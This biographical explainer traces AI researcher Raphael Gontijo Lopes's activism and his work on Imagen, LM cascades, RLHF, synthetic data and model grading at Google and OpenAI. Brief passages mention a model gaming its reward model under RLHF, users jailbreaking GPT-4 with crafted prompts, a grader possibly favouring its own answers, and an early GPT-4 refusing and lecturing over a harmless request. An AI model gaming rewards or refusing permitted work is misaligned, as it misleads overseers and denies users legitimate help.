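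The organizers argue that this assumption fails for sexuality and gender. Many people keep the information private, for good reason. Gender doesn't divide neatly into a few categories, and a person's identity can change over time. When a system works badly for a minority, the standard remedy is to collect more data, but this can endanger people where the state or their neighbours are hostile. A system can also meet a fairness condition and still do harm. For example, a social network that recommends contacts without regard to identity may send hostile strangers to queer users looking for a safe place online. The organizers also reject the idea that a face reveals sexuality, so they would not accept a program that claims to detect it that way, even if it were equally accurate for everyone.

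This is a strong objection to treating a fairness formula as sufficient. It is a weaker argument against measurement itself, which the organizers don't reject. They ran their own surveys, in which they made questions optional, allowed free-text answers and hid the smallest categories. They also criticized the US National Science Foundation for not collecting data on sexual orientation and gender identity. Their position is closer to a demand that people should control what others collect about them and why.

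The organizers also questioned whether marginalized people should help companies design AI at all when those companies put profit before their safety. One of their examples was OpenAI, which Lopes joined after leaving Google. Citing a report in *Time*, they accused it of exploiting Kenyan workers who had to read disturbing text to make ChatGPT less toxic. Lopes is a named author of the paper, but it has so many authors that there is no way to tell which passages, if any, he wrote.

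### Radical AI and Resistance AI

Lopes was also an organizer of the Radical AI Network, a decentralized group whose creators included Pratyusha Kalluri, a doctoral student at Stanford. It is unclear what he did as an organizer. Kalluri's work gives a better idea of the group's thinking. According to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Pratyusha Kalluri*, Kalluri studies how AI shifts power and believes today's systems mostly help to centralize it and to watch people. In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, Kalluri urged researchers to ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair.

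That became the theme of the Resistance AI Workshop, which Lopes, Kalluri, Agnew and 13 others organized at NeurIPS on 11 December 2020. On its website, they argued that AI research had been concentrating power in governments and companies and taking it away from marginalized communities, rather than producing neutral tools. They quoted the activist and scholar Angela Davis, "radical simply means grasping things at the root", and identified the root here as technology's tendency to rearrange power. It follows that a more accurate or less biased system may still be a bad one if it gives more control to those who already have it. The organizers wanted researchers to resist such systems and build others that "put power in the hands of the people".

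The organizers tried to run the event on the same principle, inviting almost exclusively Black women and Indigenous speakers and planning to waive as many registration fees as they could. In the abstract for NeurIPS's *Resistance AI Workshop*, they also invited researchers to work out tactics for dealing with inequality "in our own work".

In a joint statement to VentureBeat, the organizers said they were frustrated with "AI for good", a label for projects that apply AI to social problems. They thought companies could use it for "ethics-washing", or talking about ethics to improve their image. They admitted that many of them were "adjacent to big tech and academia" and needed to do more to involve people without that kind of institutional power. Lopes worked at Google Brain, where another organizer, Elliot Creager, was a student researcher. Sayash Kapoor worked at Facebook and Mariya Vasileva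 at Amazon, and most of the others were doctoral students.

On its website, the group said that power was becoming more concentrated but offered no measurements. Some of the research at the workshop dealt with the question more directly, including a comparison of how technology companies and tobacco companies fund research. Two days earlier, someone had asked Chris Bishop, who directed a Microsoft Research laboratory, whether large companies' hold on computing infrastructure and talent was stifling innovation. Bishop answered that cloud computing lets developers rent computing power instead of buying expensive hardware. His answer could serve as a partial reply to the group, although he was not responding to the workshop.

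Large companies still own the machines and set the prices, even though renting makes it easier for a small team to build something. The workshop was also mainly concerned with people who are subject to AI systems, most of whom don't plan to build one. A harder question for the organizers is who "the people" are and who may speak for them. Queer in AI faced a similar question in 2022, when EMNLP, a conference on language technology, met in Abu Dhabi and asked the group to approve its safety measures. The group refused, partly because it did not want to speak for all queer people.

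### Ending Google's sponsorship

The Resistance AI workshop took place shortly after Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, one of its speakers. Some researchers were refusing to review Google's papers in protest, and people at the company described the dismissal as censorship of research. Five months later, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) said in a joint statement that they would no longer accept sponsorship from Google. They condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and April Christina Curley. Gebru and Mitchell had led the company's Ethical AI team and Curley was a recruiter, according to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021). The three groups set no end date for refusing sponsorship, and asked Google to change its practices, allow research critical of its products and meet with the groups' leaders.

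The statement is collective, so it does not show what Lopes, who was still at Google Brain, thought or did about the decision. The decision cost Queer in AI $20,000 a year. The break did not extend to all of Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose London laboratory, DeepMind, was still a $20,000 sponsor in 2022.

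## How did he come to OpenAI, and what does he do there?

In 2022 Lopes moved from image classification to models that generate pictures and text. He co-authored two papers on such models at Google, in May and July, and by the end of November OpenAI had thanked him for his work on ChatGPT. The company has since credited him on five more models. His most specific credits, for GPT-4, are for post-training, the stage that turns a network that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

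### Imagen and Language Model Cascades

Imagen is a Google system that makes a picture from a written description. Lopes was the eighth of 13 authors on the NeurIPS paper about it, according to ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Lopes, Raphael Gontijo*. Chitwan Saharia was the first author. Lopes's share of the work is unknown.

Imagen is a diffusion model. During training, a program adds Gaussian noise to pictures, as Lopes had done to make classifiers more robust, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. Another network, which Google had trained only on text, converts the description into numbers that steer the process. At each step Imagen predicts the noise twice, with the description and without it, and combines the two predictions:

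ε̃ = w·ε(z, c) + (1 − w)·ε(z),

where z is the noisy picture, c is the description and w is a weight, usually above 1. If the prediction for one pixel is 0.5 with the description and 0.4 without it, a weight of 3 gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.7. The formula exaggerates whatever difference the description makes, so the picture matches it more closely. The first result is only 64 pixels wide, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024.

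Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging the text network improved the pictures more than enlarging the image network did. They released neither the code nor a public demo. Some of their training data came from a web collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs. In their checks, Imagen's pictures tended to show people with lighter skin and to match Western gender stereotypes about jobs.

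Lopes wrote the July paper, *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), with eleven others. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and usually picks one at random, so the same question can get different answers. People had begun to chain several calls to a model, for example one to reason, one to answer and one to check. Dohan and colleagues treated such a chain as a probabilistic program, in which each piece of text is a random variable that depends on earlier ones. They called these programs cascades.

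Suppose the question Q is how many pens remain if someone has three boxes of four pens and gives away five. The first call writes some reasoning, T, and the second reads Q and T and writes an answer, A. The probability of an answer is then

p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(T | Q) · p(A | Q, T).

Suppose the model reasons correctly 60% of the time, and then gives the right answer, "7", with a probability of 95%. The other 40% of the time, it adds where it should multiply, and answers "7" with a probability of 5%. The chance of the right answer is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. If a third call checks the reasoning, and accepts 90% of the correct reasoning and 20% of the incorrect, the chance of the right answer among the accepted runs is 0.517/0.62, or about 83%.

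A program can't add up every possible text, so in practice it samples several chains and discards those the checker rejects. It can also loop until the checker accepts an answer, or call a calculator. Dohan and colleagues showed that several existing techniques fit this description, including "chain of thought", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The paper's main contribution is a common notation for these techniques. The notation doesn't make the checker more reliable, and nearly all of the improvement in the example depends on the checker's reliability.

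### The move to OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the launch post's acknowledgements list "Rapha Gontijo Lopes" eleventh among more than 80 people. John Schulman and Barret Zoph come first, followed by ten people, including Lopes, in alphabetical order by first name. The names after those ten are no longer in alphabetical order. OpenAI does not explain the order, but the first twelve people may have been the main research team.

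His last Google papers date from mid-2022, so he probably moved between then and November. Neither the exact date nor his reason for moving is on record.

Zoph, Luke Metz and Liam Fedus, who are among the same twelve names, also came from Google Brain. Lopes had already worked with Zoph on *Naive-Student* (2020), a paper about labelling street scenes in video. One network labelled frames that no person had labelled, and a second network learned from those labels. Ekin Cubuk and Jonathon Shlens, who also worked with Lopes on robustness, were co-authors.

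### His credits on GPT-4

Four months after ChatGPT, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a much more detailed account of who did what. It names Lopes five times:

| Heading in the credits | People listed | Zoph, Metz and Fedus |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement Learning & Alignment, core contributors | 23 | all three |
| Dataset contributions | 39 | all three |
| Model safety | 26 | Zoph and Metz |
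| Model-graded evaluation infrastructure | 10 | Zoph and Fedus |
| ChatGPT evaluations | 9 | all three |

Each core contributor has a short description, and Lopes is the only one described as "Synthetic data". Many of the other descriptions include the word "lead", such as those for Zoph (overall training), Metz (infrastructure) and Fedus (the "data flywheel"). His does not, so saying that he led the synthetic data work, rather than that he was a core contributor to it, would be a guess.

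The credits do not show what he built. OpenAI withheld details of how it constructed its datasets and trained the model, citing competition and safety.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. For ChatGPT, OpenAI described the process as follows:

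1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could consult suggestions from a model as they wrote. OpenAI trained a first version of the chatbot to imitate these conversations, together with older examples of instructions and answers.
2. Trainers then talked to the chatbot. OpenAI picked one of its messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them.
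3. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives an answer a score meant to reflect how much people would like it.
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

The usual way to train a reward model is to treat the gap between two scores as a prediction about people:

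P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that a person will prefer A about 73% of the time. When a person actually prefers B, training moves the scores closer together or reverses them. The last stage usually also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the first version of the chatbot, because a model under pressure to raise its score can find answers that please the reward model and nobody else.

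When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI acknowledged that it was often wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. OpenAI also said that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Ratings show which answer people preferred, which may not be the correct one.

OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. On TruthfulQA, a test in which the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, it was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF but improved a great deal afterwards. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but afterwards the match was significantly worse.

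### Synthetic data

People are slow at writing and ranking, and expert trainers are expensive. Synthetic data are training examples that a model produces instead. Lopes had worked on a version of this idea as a student, when he reconstructed images from a network's stored activations to train a smaller network.

The system card that OpenAI published with the GPT-4 report contains a clear example, although the company doesn't credit it to Lopes or anyone else in particular. It concerns answers that add facts missing from a text the user has supplied. The procedure runs as follows:

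1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. GPT-4 reads the prompt and the answer and lists any invented facts.
3. If there are some, GPT-4 rewrites the answer without them.
4. GPT-4 checks the new version. If it finds nothing wrong, OpenAI keeps the old and new answers as a pair, with the new one marked as better. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

The pairs then go into the reward model's training data alongside human rankings. This is a cascade in the sense of the 2022 paper, with a loop and a checker. It also has the weakness of the pens example, since GPT-4 can only remove mistakes it detects. If it marks a false statement as correct, the reward model will learn to favour that statement. The method works best when checking an answer is easier than writing one, as when the relevant text is available for comparison.

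### One model grading another

Similarly, a language model can mark answers so that people don't have to. In a model-graded evaluation, the model receives a question, another model's answer and usually marking instructions, and returns a score. This is useful for essays and conversations, which a program can't mark by looking for a single correct word.

For GPT-4, OpenAI used model grading during training too, in what it called rule-based reward models. Ordinary RLHF had left GPT-4 inconsistent about safety. It sometimes helped with dangerous requests, and sometimes refused harmless ones, partly because trainers had received incomplete instructions. A rule-based reward model is a copy of GPT-4 that acts as a marker. It reads the answer, often with the prompt, and a set of rules written by people. It then puts the answer into a category, such as:

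- a refusal in the desired style
- a refusal in an undesired style, for example an evasive or rambling one
- an answer with forbidden content
- a safe answer that does not refuse

The category determines which kind of response gets an extra reward during training. If someone asks how to make a bomb, GPT-4 gets the reward for refusing properly. If someone asks where to buy cheap cigarettes, it gets the reward for answering. An early version refused the cigarette question and lectured the user about smoking. The later one warned about the health risks and suggested local tobacco shops.

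OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and followed company policy on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often. These figures cover all the safety measures together, so they don't show how much the rule-based reward models contributed. Users could still get around the restrictions with specially written prompts.

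Lopes had seen in image research how much a model's score depends on how its answers are marked. He was the third of five authors on *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), for which Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every remaining mistake attributed to a few top models on ImageNet and concluded that nearly half were not mistakes.

Model graders have the same problem, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, illustrates. MultiChallenge is a test of whether a model keeps track of instructions over a long conversation, and its standard grader was GPT-4o. OpenAI found that GPT-4o often marked answers wrongly, so it repeated the marking with o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers:

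| Model tested | Score with GPT-4o as grader | Score with o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 15.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.3% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 43.8% | 50.1% |
| o3-mini | 39.9% | 50.2% |

The new grader raised every score and more than doubled GPT-4.1 nano's, moving it ahead of GPT-4o mini. It also put o3-mini a tenth of a point ahead of GPT-4.5. o3-mini was grading its own answers and could have favoured them, but it gained less from the change than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano did. A company using such scores to choose between models could reach a different decision just by changing the grader.

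### From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1

The credits for later models are less specific. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists Lopes as one of about 200 core contributors under "Language". GPT-4o was the company's first model to handle text, images and sound in a single network. Fedus and Metz led its language post-training, and Zoph and Schulman led the post-training organization. OpenAI again used both techniques listed in his GPT-4 credits, generating synthetic data to address some problems that outside testers had found and scoring the model's behaviour with automatic graders, human markers or both.

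His role seems to have been smaller in o1, the company's first reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to produce a long chain of thought before it replies. OpenAI's credits for the research on reasoning are divided into foundational contributors, core contributors and contributors, and Lopes and Metz are in the third group. Managers are listed separately, with Fedus under leadership and Zoph under executive leadership. David Dohan, the first author of *Language Model Cascades*, was a core contributor.

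Lopes had a more prominent credit on GPT-4.5, which came out on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) names him among just over 20 "foundational contributors", whose list comes before those for research, scaling and safety. OpenAI doesn't define the term. Fedus is listed under executive leadership, while Zoph and Metz do not appear.

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to improve a model mainly by making it larger and training it on more data, without teaching it to reason before answering. OpenAI said that new techniques for training large models "with data derived from smaller models" also made GPT-4.5 easier to steer and better at natural conversation. Distillation, the subject of Lopes's first paper, usually works in the other direction, using a large model to train a smaller one. The new techniques are also close to his credited work on GPT-4, but OpenAI did not name the people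 who developed them.

Willison (2025) reported in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* that Lopes called the model "(probably) the largest model in the world" on the day of its release. OpenAI didn't disclose its size, so outsiders could not check this, and his "probably" suggests that he could not be certain about other companies' models. Its price was at least consistent with a very large model. Developers paid $75 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to GPT-4.5, compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o. Willison also found it slow. GPT-4.5 invented answers to 37.1% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, down from GPT-4o's 61.8%. But it scored only 36.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while the much cheaper o3-mini scored 87.3%.

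In April, OpenAI announced a replacement for developers, GPT-4.1, a family of models with improvements in coding, following instructions and handling long documents. It cost less than GPT-4.5 and did as well or better on many tasks, and OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July. Lopes also worked on GPT-4.1, and OpenAI lists him as one of its 39 core research contributors. Zoph, Metz and Fedus are not in the credits.

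### His present role

Lopes is not among the several hundred contributors OpenAI named for GPT-5 in August 2025. He apparently stayed at the company, so he may have been working on something else. A copy of his X profile from June 2026 reads "making models programmable @ openai", with no job title, team, or explanation of what he means by "programmable".
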